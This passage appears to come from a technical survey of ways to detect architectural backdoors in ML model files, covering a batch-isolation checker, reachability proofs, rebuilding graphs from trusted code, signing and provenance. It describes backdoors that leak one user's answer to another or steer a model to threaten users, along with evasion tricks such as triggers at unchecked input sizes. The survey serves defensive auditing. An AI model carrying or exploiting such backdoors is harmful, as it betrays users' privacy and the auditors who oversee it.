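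### Flow rules for chips

Chip designers often restrict what a secret can influence. For example, an encryption key must never influence the port engineers use to test the finished chip. Gate-level information-flow tracking checks such a rule by giving every signal a second bit, called the taint, which is 1 if the key can influence the signal. Each type of gate has its own rule for passing the taint from its inputs to its output.

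Suppose an AND gate combines a signal a, which depends on the key, with a signal b, which does not. If b is 0, the output is 0 whatever the key is, so no taint gets through. If b is 1, the output equals a and takes over its taint. The general rule is:

```
taint(a AND b) = (a AND taint(b)) OR (b AND taint(a)) OR (taint(a) AND taint(b))
```

A trojan that connects the key to the port only when b takes a rare value would escape almost every test. A formal tool considers both values of b, so the rarity doesn't matter. One such tool checked rules of this kind and found trojans in a digit-recognition circuit within a second.

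Some outputs, such as the encrypted text, are supposed to depend on the key. The engineer has to permit that flow, so the analysis misses a trojan that exploits it.

Proof-carrying hardware shifts the work of proving to the seller. The buyer and seller agree on a set of rules, and the seller delivers the circuit with a proof that it obeys them. Finding the proof can take a lot of time and effort, but the buyer can check it quickly with a small program. The buyer doesn't need a golden design and doesn't have to trust the seller. The proof covers only the agreed rules, so the buyer has to think of the right ones in advance.

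### One user's request and another user's answer

Küchler and colleagues found a good rule for model graphs, in a paper accepted at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). When a server processes several users' requests in one batch, each user's output may depend only on that user's own input. This is a non-interference property. It doesn't define what a correct answer would be, so the same rule works for an image classifier and a chatbot.

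Three kinds of backdoor break this rule. The first copies another user's answer into the attacker's, and the second replaces another user's answer with the attacker's. Both work every time the trigger appears, because they only move data within the batch. The third shifts the model's internal values in a chosen direction while the model processes another user's request. This shift can make the model repeat that user's question in its answer, which exposes the question too.

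Steering is less reliable. In one test, Küchler and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, threaten to report the user to a security team. The model did so in 3% to 99% of cases, depending on which layers they altered, compared with 2% for the unmodified model.

The two copying backdoors together added 19 operators to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 KB to a 5.7 GB file. Childress and colleagues list all three kinds among backdoors whose logic is split over many parts of the graph. But the copying backdoor that the paper shows in detail consists of two compact groups of operators, one that detects the trigger and one that moves the data. These groups are hard to find by eye because the graph around them is so large.

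### Labels that record influence

To enforce the rule, Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker. It reads an ONNX graph and gives every tensor a shadow tensor of the same shape, which holds a label for each element. The labels record whose input could have influenced the element. The check has three stages:

1. Label the inputs. Each user's part of the batch gets that user's number, and the weights get a neutral label.
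2. Pass the labels through the graph, operator by operator.
3. Compare the labels on the outputs with the expected ones. If user 1's answer carries any label except user 1's, the model fails.

A full list of the users who influenced a value would take up a lot of memory. With 64 users in a batch, every element of every tensor would need 64 yes-or-no entries. But the checker only has to distinguish values that depend on no user, on one user or on several. For that it is enough to keep the lowest and the highest user number, together with a flag that shows whether the value is random. When an operator combines two values, it combines their labels as follows:

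```
new flags   = all flags from both labels
new minimum = the smaller of the two minimums
new maximum = the larger of the two maximums
```

The neutral label has a minimum of +∞ and a maximum of −∞, so it never changes the label it meets. Leaving out the flags, some combinations look like this:

| First label | Second label | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Neutral | (1, 1) | Only user 1 |
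| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Only user 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | More than one user |
| (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | More than one user |
| (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | More than one user |

The label (1, 3) doesn't show whether user 2 had any influence, but mixing users 1 and 3 already breaks the rule. A mixed label can never become single again, because combining it with another label cannot raise its minimum or lower its maximum. An attacker therefore cannot hide a leak by sending the mixed value through more operators.

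The rule for most operators is simple. An activation function leaves the label unchanged, an addition combines the labels of its two inputs, and a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the elements that go into each result. Reshaping a tensor rearranges its labels in the same way.

Operators that pick elements from one tensor at positions given by another are harder to check. If the positions are stored constants, the checker can determine which elements the operator picks. If they are random or depend on a user's input, the checker must treat every element as one the operator could pick.

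This cautious assumption exposes the copying backdoors. Such a backdoor must use the trigger to select between one user's values and another's, then put the result into a user's answer. Because the result could be either user's values, it carries both labels. The checker reports the leak without activating the trigger, so a longer or rarer trigger does not help the attacker avoid detection.

Security tools for phone apps track sensitive data in a similar way. According to Küchler and colleagues, these tools can usually report only potential leaks, because ordinary programs have complicated control flow. The control flow in a model graph is limited enough to allow a proof.

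### A leak through dynamic quantization

The checker also finds unintended leaks. One comes from dynamic quantization, which converts a tensor to 8-bit numbers while the model runs. The ONNX operator, *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, finds the lowest and highest values in the whole tensor and divides the range between them into 255 steps. If the tensor holds a batch, the range covers all the users in it, so one user's values can change how another's are rounded.

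Suppose two users share a batch, the lowest value in the tensor is 0, and the highest comes from user 2. One of user 1's values is 0.47. The table shows what happens to it when user 2 sends a different request:

| | User 2's highest value is 2.55 | User 2's highest value is 25.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| User 1's value | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Stored 8-bit number | 47 | 5 |
| Value after conversion back | 0.47 | 0.50 |

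User 1 sent the same request both times, but the model continued with a different number. This happened because finding the range combines values labeled (1, 1) with values labeled (2, 2), which gives the label (1, 2). The step size gets this label and passes it to every 8-bit number in the tensor, so both users' answers end up with mixed labels.

User 1 could in principle learn from tiny changes in the answer that another user's request produced a large value. Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be difficult to exploit. An engineer could remove it by computing a separate range for each user, which would require storing more step sizes.

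### Results for 1,680 model files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on public models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. In May 2025 the collection had 546 repositories, and they used the 519 with permissive licences. After leaving out redundant model versions, they had 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks between users | 361 | 21.5% |
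| Leak found | 269 | 16.0% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 62.5% |

Of the 630 files with a verdict, 269 (43%) leaked. Dynamic quantization caused all of these leaks, so none of them was a backdoor. Benign conversion steps break the rule quite often, and a user who enforces it will have to repair or replace many ordinary models.

The 1,050 files without a verdict each failed a requirement for the analysis. Before the checker can pass labels through a graph, the file must pass ONNX's own validity check, and every tensor in it must have a known, fixed size. It must also be clear whether the model uses batching and which dimension of each input and output separates the users. The checker also needs a label rule for every operator in the graph. Failing any of these requirements is not evidence for or against a backdoor, because the file was not examined for one.

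Some of these obstacles come from the scale of the study. Many models accept inputs of any length, so the researchers had to choose a default size based on each input's name and verify special cases by hand. They point out that an engineer about to deploy one model should already know its settings. Missing operator rules are a more lasting problem, because model developers keep introducing new operators.

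Time was not a serious obstacle, because even the largest models took less than 30 minutes to check on a server with 32 virtual processors, and each version needs only one check.

### Limits of the certificate

Each certificate covers one set of input sizes. If the auditor checks a model for eight users and prompts of 128 tokens, the proof does not cover prompts of 129 tokens, and an attacker could build a backdoor that activates only at that size. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise checking every variant that will run in production. The method does not work for models in which a tensor's size depends on what the user sends.

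The labels can also indicate influence where there is none. The result of x − x is always zero, but the checker would still give it the label of whichever user supplied x. A more important example is the mask that language models use to stop some tokens from influencing others. The mask typically adds a very large negative number to the scores that determine how much each blocked token counts, and the next step turns these scores into weights of zero. A rule that only combines labels would still treat the blocked tokens as an influence. Gate-level tracking avoids this false alarm because an AND gate with a constant 0 input passes no taint on.

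Scherer (2025) addresses the same problem in WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. His tool, Wanilla, tracks taints and also reasons about the values themselves, so it can remove a taint that is no longer warranted given the value. A similar step for model graphs could certify more models, but would require more computation and a more complicated checker.

Some popular designs actually break the rule. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing step sends each token to one of several sub-networks. Earlier research that Küchler and colleagues cite found that some forms of routing let one user's tokens affect another's, because all the tokens in the batch compete for places in the sub-networks. The operator of such a model has to change the routing or process each user's tokens separately.

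A proof also depends on the tools behind it. People wrote the label rules, and a mistake in one could cause a leaking model to be certified. The study relied on other tools to validate each file and calculate its tensor sizes, and the ONNX security documentation lists "limited formal verification" of ONNX's own checker and size calculation as a known limitation. After the check, a compiler must also translate the graph faithfully. The method does not cover leaks through running time, because the labels track only data and decisions.

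### When the user's own input is the trigger

Most architectural backdoors involve only one user. For example, a user submits a picture with a checkerboard in the corner, and the model returns the wrong label to that same user. No forbidden influence occurs, because a user's picture is supposed to determine that user's label.

In the four-input model from the worked example, a, b, c and d all come from the same request. If user 1 sends them, they carry the label (1, 1), and so does everything the detector computes from them, including v and the changed score of class 0. As long as the graph processes each user's scores separately, the checker would correctly certify the model as safe for batching, even though the backdoor would still work.

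The checker could catch some of these backdoors by accident. An *If* operator selects one branch for the whole batch, so user 1's input can affect which branch produces user 2's answer, and a checker with a rule for *If* would report a leak. An attacker can avoid this by using arithmetic conditions, which are evaluated separately for each user.

Other flow rules can help in particular applications. For example, a model that assesses loan applications may receive the applicant's reference number to return with the result. The number should not influence the decision, and a checker could use two labels to prove that it doesn't. But the checker could not rule out a trigger in the applicant's stated income, because income has to influence the decision. The rule would have to distinguish proper from improper uses of income, which requires a specification that a trained model lacks.

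### Asking whether a branch can run

If the auditor already suspects part of a graph, a narrower question may be enough. Reachability analysis asks whether any allowed input can bring about a certain internal state. For a suspected trigger detector with the result v, the question to the solver is:

```
Is there an allowed input x for which v(x) = 1?
```

Unlike equivalence checking, this needs only the suspect graph. The auditor can also discard everything v does not depend on. In the worked example, that leaves 18 operators and no trained layers.

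As in the equivalence proof, the solver starts from v = 1 and works backwards. The last AND gate outputs 1 only if p and q are both 1. For p to be 1, the sign operator in its gate must output 0, which requires (1 − a) + b = 0. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, neither term can be negative, so a must be 1 and b must be 0. In the same way, q = 1 requires c + d = 0, so c and d are both 0. The solver returns the input 1, 0, 0, 0, and the auditor can confirm the result by running the model on it.

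A positive answer does not prove that there is a backdoor, because useful branches can run too. The auditor can learn more by excluding the first solution and asking for another. In this case there is none, so v responds to exactly one combination of four values, whereas a step that limits large numbers would respond to a range of inputs. The auditor can also add a condition on the output, such as "v = 1 and the model predicts class 0", to check whether the branch can determine the model's prediction.

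If no allowed input can trigger a branch, the auditor can remove the branch without changing the model's output. This depends on which inputs are allowed. Suppose a detector requires a pixel to be exactly 0.5, and pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255 divided by 255. The pixel would have to be 127.5 before the division, so no ordinary picture can activate the detector. But a service that accepts inputs after the division could still receive 0.5. The proof therefore has to cover every input the deployed model can receive, not just those its normal preprocessing produces.

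### How large a network a solver can handle

The four-input detector is easy to analyse because it has only three sign operators. Its sums are never negative, so each operator can output only 0 or 1, and the solver has at most eight combinations to consider. A detector that reads the model's internal values is much harder. HiddenLayer's backdoor for German shepherds, for example, responds to what the classifier has recognised, so finding an input that activates it requires reasoning backwards through the trained network.

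Neural network verifiers solve this kind of problem. Their main difficulty is again the two cases of each ReLU, but not every ReLU needs both. If a ReLU's input can only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, it is always positive and the solver can ignore the ReLU. If the input can lie anywhere from −3 to 5, the ReLU is undecided and the solver may have to examine both cases. Good verifiers rule out most combinations of cases without trying them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs.

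That number depends on how much the input may vary, so no single network size marks the limit. Reluplex, an early verifier from 2017, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, for wide ranges of their five inputs. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of activation values, but mostly for small changes to a given picture, which leave most units decided. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has to allow every possible picture, and most units are then undecided. Checking every possible prompt to a large language model is far beyond this kind of case-by-case search.

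Childress and colleagues also name scale as a main barrier to formal verification, especially for compiled models that differ from their source.

The auditor can sometimes avoid analyzing the trained layers by cutting the graph just before the detector and letting the solver choose any values at the cut. If the detector cannot fire even then, it cannot fire in the full model. If it can fire, the result is inconclusive, because real inputs may never produce those values. The auditor can then calculate limits on the values at the cut that hold for every real input, and run the solver again within those limits.

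A small detector is not always easy to solve either, since an attacker could base it on cryptography that solvers cannot invert.

### AI-written proofs

When automatic solvers fail, a person can still write a proof by hand, but this has usually taken too much work. seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, has a complete proof that it meets its specification. According to Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, experts spent years on the specification before any proof mattered.

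AI has made these proofs easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 MB.

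The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. No person has to read them, because a small program, the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this automatic checking makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

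Claude or a similar model could help an auditor of model graphs by writing label rules for operators that the Batch Isolation Checker does not yet support, and proving each rule correct. That would give a verdict on some of the 1,050 unsettled files and reduce the need to trust handwritten rules. The model could also look for a mathematical proof that a suspicious branch can never run, in cases where a solver would have too many possibilities to check one by one. This is more promising for structured arithmetic than for trained layers, whose behaviour may have no short explanation.

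Proofs about compiled programs could also reduce the need to trust the compiler. The libraries in Anthropic's project ran on a mathematical model of RISC-V, a fairly simple type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete program on x86 processors, which are more complicated and far more common. Anthropic's proofs assume a single thread, but neural networks usually run on graphics processors, which perform many operations in parallel, so an auditor would also need a formal model of that hardware.

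Even if proofs become easier to produce, there is still no rule that defines hidden behaviour. Anthropic's project had a rule for failure from the start, because the libraries came with tests that defined a failure, and a crash is a failure in any program. The rule "No user may influence another user's answer" is just as general. But nobody can yet prove that "the model contains no hidden behaviour", because that statement doesn't define which behaviour counts as hidden.

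An AI model could also write the rule, but Tolmach and Klaus warn that it may state the wrong one without anyone noticing. They cite a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof language accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another example, an AI model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct result is 45). The model added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the claim no longer applied to anything and could be proved.

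The same mistake would be dangerous in an audit. For the four-input model, the statement "v is 0 for every input in which a is less than 1" is true and easy to prove. A proof checker would accept the proof, but the statement leaves out the one input that activates the backdoor. The auditor can leave the proof to the checker, but has to read the statement and make sure that its conditions cover every input an attacker could send.

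## Whether anything can replace the missing reference

Flow rules work without a clean copy of the model, but they cover only behaviour that someone can forbid in advance. Knowing what the graph should look like helps a great deal in finding other hidden logic. Researchers disagree about whether an auditor can learn this when nobody has a copy known to be clean. Langford et al. and Clifford et al. hold that only provenance can give real assurance. Some hardware researchers are more optimistic and construct a substitute for the missing reference.

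### How chip engineers manage without a clean chip

One hardware method, self-referencing, compares parts of a single chip with each other. In *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022) compare the speeds of two paths that contain the same number and types of gates. The suspect path runs through a wire that rarely switches, where an attacker would probably attach a trojan, and the other path is the reference. On a slow chip, both paths are slower in proportion, but a trojan's payload gate slows only the path it is on.

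Suppose the paths normally take 80 and 100 picoseconds:

| Chip | Reference path | Suspect path |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80 | 100 |
| 10% slower | 88 | 110 |
| Typical, with a trojan gate | 80 | 110 |

The suspect path takes 110 picoseconds in both of the last two chips. An engineer who measured only that path could not tell them apart, but measuring the reference path too would show that one chip is merely slow.

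Vaikuntapu and colleagues simulate clean chips to decide how far a pair of paths may deviate from the expected relation. They tested nine small benchmark circuits with 500 clean and 500 altered chips. Even with the least favourable pair, the method detected every trojan in eight circuits and 99% in the ninth. It raised no false alarms in six circuits and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean chips in the other three. If a circuit has no matching path, the designer must add gates to create one, which enlarged one circuit by 14.2%.

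Another approach is to predict a clean chip's measurements. Design software estimates the delay of every path before manufacture, but real chips deviate from these estimates, partly because factories keep adjusting their processes. *LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to correct the estimates, using 48 features of each path, such as its number of gates and length of wiring. It then averages each path's measured delay over many chips and flags the path if the average is too far from the corrected estimate. In simulations, this found close to 90% of the trojans.

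Both methods remove the need for a clean chip but still require a clean design. Vaikuntapu and colleagues choose their paths from a trusted netlist, and Vakil and colleagues start from trusted design data. A trojan already in the design would be included in their expected measurements. In a model file, the graph is itself the design, so the auditor lacks the trusted design that both methods require. The closest equivalent is trusted source code for the architecture that the publisher has declared.

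### Rebuilding the graph from trusted code

If a publisher describes a download as a ResNet-18, the auditor can discard the supplied graph and build a new one:

1. Take the code for the declared architecture from an independent source, such as a widely used library.
2. Read only the weights from the download, and check that each tensor has a place of the right shape in the trusted code.
3. Load the weights and measure the rebuilt model's accuracy.
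4. Compare its scores with those of the downloaded model on ordinary inputs.

Loading the weights into a clean model removes an architectural backdoor without finding it. It doesn't matter how rare the trigger is, how the attacker disguised the logic gates, or whether the signal takes an interleaved path. In the four-input model from the worked example, the weights belong to two ordinary layers, so they fit into a clean two-layer model without the operators that compute v and change the scores.

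The weights still work because an exact detector has no effect on training. A less exact detector, such as the checkerboard formula, leaks small values that the network adapts to during training. Removing that detector could reduce accuracy somewhat, but a little fine-tuning would probably restore it.

Rebuilding can also produce evidence of an attack. A detector with stored constants, or with its own trained weights as in *DeepPayload*, leaves tensors that have no place in the trusted code. The auditor can also export the rebuilt model and compare its graph with the suspect model's graph, operator by operator.

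How easily a user can rebuild the model from trusted code depends on the file format. A safetensors file contains no graph, so its user already has to get the model's code elsewhere. But according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), only 6.6% of the Hugging Face models released with weights used this format. A GGUF file also contains no graph. The program that runs it, usually llama.cpp, builds the graph from its own code, so anyone who uses a trusted copy of that program is already rebuilding the model.

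An ONNX file takes more work because converters rename and merge tensors. Many converters, for example, merge a normalisation layer into the convolution before it, so the file lacks tensors that the trusted code needs. The auditor can apply the same merge to the trusted model before loading the weights.

Rebuilding fails in three situations:

- If the architecture is new, the only code for it may come from the publisher, who could have written the backdoor into it. On Hugging Face, one warning sign is a model that loads only if the user sets *trust_remote_code*, a flag that allows the model's own code to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes the flag as an acknowledgement of the risk.
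- If the model uses custom operators, the auditor has to rewrite them from their documentation or trust the publisher's version.
- If the hidden logic is in the weights, rebuilding copies it faithfully. The attack in *(A)iSpy* would survive, for example.

The rebuilt model also needs a trustworthy compiler. Even so, for a well-known architecture, rebuilding protects better against architectural backdoors than any search of the graph and usually takes less work, so an auditor should try it first.

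### Partial references

The auditor can compare the file with several other things if rebuilding is impossible or if they need to know whether someone tampered with it.

Public implementations of ResNet differ in harmless details such as strides (step sizes) and convolutions, partly because one programmer adapted the network to the small images in CIFAR-10. A mismatch with one implementation is therefore weak evidence of tampering. An auditor who compares the graph with several implementations can concentrate on operators that have no counterpart in any of them. A changed stride or a smaller convolution would not explain a path from the raw input to the score of one class.

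This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the implementations are independent. If three programmers copied the same backdoored file, all three versions will match and the comparison will miss the backdoor. The Transformers and vLLM versions that Emerge compares are more independent because separate teams wrote them, so an attacker would have to alter both.

Comparing layers within one model is the closest equivalent of self-referencing. Language models repeat the same block of operators dozens of times, so an extra branch in one block stands out. The comparison also shortens the audit. If a graph has 4,000 operators and 3,840 of them belong to 32 identical blocks of 120, the auditor has to read only one block and the 160 operators outside the blocks, or 280 in total.

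Some models alternate between two or more kinds of layer, so the auditor should compare only layers of the same kind. A more serious limitation is that the beginning and end of a model each occur only once, so the auditor has nothing in the model to compare them with. They are also the most likely places for a detector that must survive retraining.

An attacker could also add the same operators to every block. Vaikuntapu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in chips, where a trojan gate in both paths would go undetected. They consider this unlikely because an attacker choosing pairs of paths at random would have at most about a one in 185,000 chance of picking the right pair. Their argument doesn't apply to model files, because a short program can alter every block, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which ones the auditor will compare.

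When a publisher offers the same model as a PyTorch file and an ONNX file, one can sometimes serve as a reference for the other. If someone added a branch to the ONNX file after conversion, exporting the PyTorch version again will produce a graph without it. But if the branch was already in the PyTorch version, a faithful converter will have copied it, as in the tests by Ring and Divyanshu.

A fine-tuned model can be compared with its base model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights and leaves most of the graph alone, so the two graphs should be nearly the same. Common exceptions are adapters, which add small matrix multiplications in a regular pattern, and a new output layer for a different set of classes. The weights may differ everywhere, so comparing them is of little use.

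The auditor first has to know which model is the base. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models declare a base model. Some of the others have no base because they were trained from scratch.

What each comparison can reveal depends on where the backdoor entered:

| Where the backdoor is | Rebuilding from trusted code | Another format of the release | Base model |
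|---|---|---|---|
| Added to one converted file of a well-known model | Removes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Added to the graph during fine-tuning of a well-known model | Removes it | Contains it too | Exposes it |
| In the developer's code for a new architecture | Impossible without independent code | Contains it too | Contains it too |
| Only in the weights | Keeps it | Graphs match | Graphs match |

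### Thompson's argument and the case for provenance

Provenance is most attractive where these substitutes fail. The argument for it goes back to *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. It also recognises its own source code and adds the same malicious behaviour to each new version of itself. Someone could then delete the attack from the compiler's source code, and a new version compiled with the compromised compiler would still contain it, so reading the source of either program would not reveal the attack.

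Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code unless they created all of it themselves. Langford and colleagues apply this conclusion to neural networks. Researchers have put backdoors into almost every part of the process that produces a model, including the training data, the architecture and the compiler. An attacker who controls any one part can affect every model that passes through it. Langford and colleagues conclude that a user can truly trust a model only if it has full provenance.

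Clifford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from ImpNet, which adds its backdoor only during compilation. They call for provenance along the whole chain, from the data to the hardware specification. For safety-critical uses, they advise rejecting precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody outside the company can verify. They accept that this may make models run less efficiently.

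Real incidents support their concern. Langford and colleagues cite a malicious dependency that reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds in late 2022. They also describe how attackers on Hugging Face registered model names that previous owners had given up, so that programs loading those models by name received the attackers' files. A familiar name therefore does not prove where a model came from, and rebuilding from a trusted library would not help if the library itself were compromised.

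In the 2000s, however, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test called diverse double-compiling that can detect the kind of attack Thompson described. The auditor builds the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the final result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. Thompson's hidden code would cause a difference unless the unrelated compiler contained it too, so the auditor doesn't have to prove that the unrelated compiler is free of every other attack.

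This supports the view that a reference can be constructed, but it requires builds that always give the same result. Clifford and colleagues also consider using several compilers in a different way, with each one translating a different layer. They advise against it because every additional compiler is another possible target, and a malicious compiler for the first layer could still do harm.

### Signatures and transparency logs

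A digital signature is the most widely available form of provenance for models. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. A user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even a single operator in a signed file.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it works with models of any format and size. In June, OpenSSF (2025) published a specification that keeps the signature in a separate file, so publishers do not have to repackage their models. NVIDIA uses this standard to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and IBM has published signatures for its Granite models. OpenSSF also worked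 with Google's model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

A transparency log adds a public record of who signed what. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes one such log, Rekor, which records signing events so that anyone can check a model's signature against the record. A developer who watches the log can notice a signature made in their name without permission. The log does not inspect the model, so it will also record a signature on a backdoored file.

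The signature also has to cover the right files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and that signing the whole release is rare on open model hubs. This gap is especially serious for architectural backdoors, because if the code that defines the graph is unsigned, an attacker can replace it without invalidating the signature on the weights.

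The best figures on adoption are from before the OpenSSF tool. Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured how often publishers signed their work in 2023:

| Registry | Contents | Signed | Valid signatures among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
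| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (recorded sets of changes to a model's files), and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The rates have probably changed since the count, which didn't include signatures made with the newer tool.

The comparison also suggests that registries could increase adoption by requiring signatures, which only Maven Central does among the four. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that changes in a registry's own policy affected signing, but they found no significant rise after well-known attacks or new government standards. If large model hubs required signatures, most new models would probably have them soon afterwards, although Maven's figures show that many of the signatures might be invalid.

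### Reproducible export

A more informative kind of provenance records how someone made a file, in enough detail for others to remake it. If someone independent gets exactly the same bytes from the same source, nobody has to trust the person who converted the model. Ordinary software has made much progress towards this kind of reproducibility. In continuous tests of Debian, a version of Linux, more than 96% of packages are reproducible.

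Converted models rarely come with enough information to reproduce them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce its file. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were probably available, but there was no record of the software environment. Only 19 of the 198 descriptions gave the version of llama.cpp the publisher had used.

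The missing information turned out to be small. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. With the information in the descriptions alone, they succeeded with one. They then added two details:

- the precision chosen for each tensor, which they could read from the published file
- a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it computes a × b + c

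With these, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a common type of processor. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp, and they could not reproduce it in any environment they tried. Fixing the compiler setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested.

Calibration statistics were harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed them for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched the originals exactly. The differences were tiny, but using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the original statistics with a hash.

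These experiments concern only weights. For an ONNX file, the record would also have to name the exporter, its version and the optimisation settings. An auditor with that record could regenerate the graph from its source, and any operator someone added after export would be missing from the new copy. In this case provenance supplies the information needed to build a reference, so the two sides of the debate disagree less than they seem to.

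### A signature shows who made a file

The main objection to provenance is that an authentic model can still be malicious. In the number-plate example, the publisher is the attacker and could sign the backdoored model with a genuine key, so every check would pass. Clifford and colleagues point out that even if the publisher is honest, the user has to trust the publisher's whole supply chain.

Reproducible export can partly replace the missing reference. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file as easily as a clean one, but that reproducing the file would expose the change. If the source model already contains a backdoor, however, an honest converter will carry it over, and the reproduced file will match.

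A signed provenance record is still useful after an attack because it shows who released the file, which other models came from the same source, and at which step an unexplained operator first appeared. It also discourages attackers who want to stay anonymous.

The claim that only provenance can give assurance is therefore too strong for the graph of a well-known architecture. A user who rebuilds a ResNet-18 from a trusted library gets rid of any branch added to the downloaded graph, whoever published the weights. The claim is more convincing for complete models, because rebuilding the graph does not check the weights or the compiler, and for new architectures that only their developer has implemented. A full provenance record would let an auditor trace such a new graph back to the developer's source code, but the auditor would then have to read that code or trust the developer.

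## Whether a backdoor can be built to escape inspection of the graph

An auditor reading an unfamiliar graph has the advantage that every operator is in the file. But a careful attacker may be able to make the hidden logic unrecognisable by studying the auditor's methods and designing around them, as *DeTrust* demonstrated for chips. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient method can find them, including methods not yet invented. However, these proofs cover fewer cases than the word "undetectable" suggests.

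### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret backdoor key, which it can use to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

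The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the company's model from one that an honest company would have produced with the same training method. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition doesn't rule out detection by a slower program, such as one that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and the security of online banking depends on similar assumptions.

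The strength of the claim depends on what the auditor can see. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box auditor gets every weight, every other parameter and even the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. Someone who audits a model file has white-box access, so a purely black-box result is weak evidence about what such an audit can find.

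Both versions compare the suspect model with an honest one. If the honest procedure always produces the same graph, a single added operator reveals the backdoor, however well the attacker protects the trigger. A backdoor that is undetectable in the white-box sense must therefore leave the graph unchanged or use a kind of graph that honest developers also produce. When only the developer has implemented a new architecture, the auditor doesn't know what graph the honest procedure would have produced, and so can't use the definition as a practical test.

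### A visible check with a hidden trigger

The most general result by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any model and relies on digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the owner of the private key can create one. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and, if so, overrides the normal answer. The auditor can read the public key in the file but would need the private key to produce an input that passes this check.

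The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplication is a candidate. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quicker than finding the two factors of 8,633. For well-chosen numbers with more than 600 digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

Under this assumption, no efficient program can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers, even if the program can read the whole backdoored model. But Goldwasser and colleagues state that they do not try to hide the check itself from such a reader. The result therefore hides the presence of a backdoor, as well as its trigger, only from an auditor who cannot look inside the model.

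| Question | Auditor who sees only the answers | Auditor who reads the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain a hidden check? | Cannot tell | Can find the operators |
| Which input passes the check? | Cannot find one | Cannot find one |
| What happens when an input passes? | Cannot tell | Can set the check's result by hand and see |

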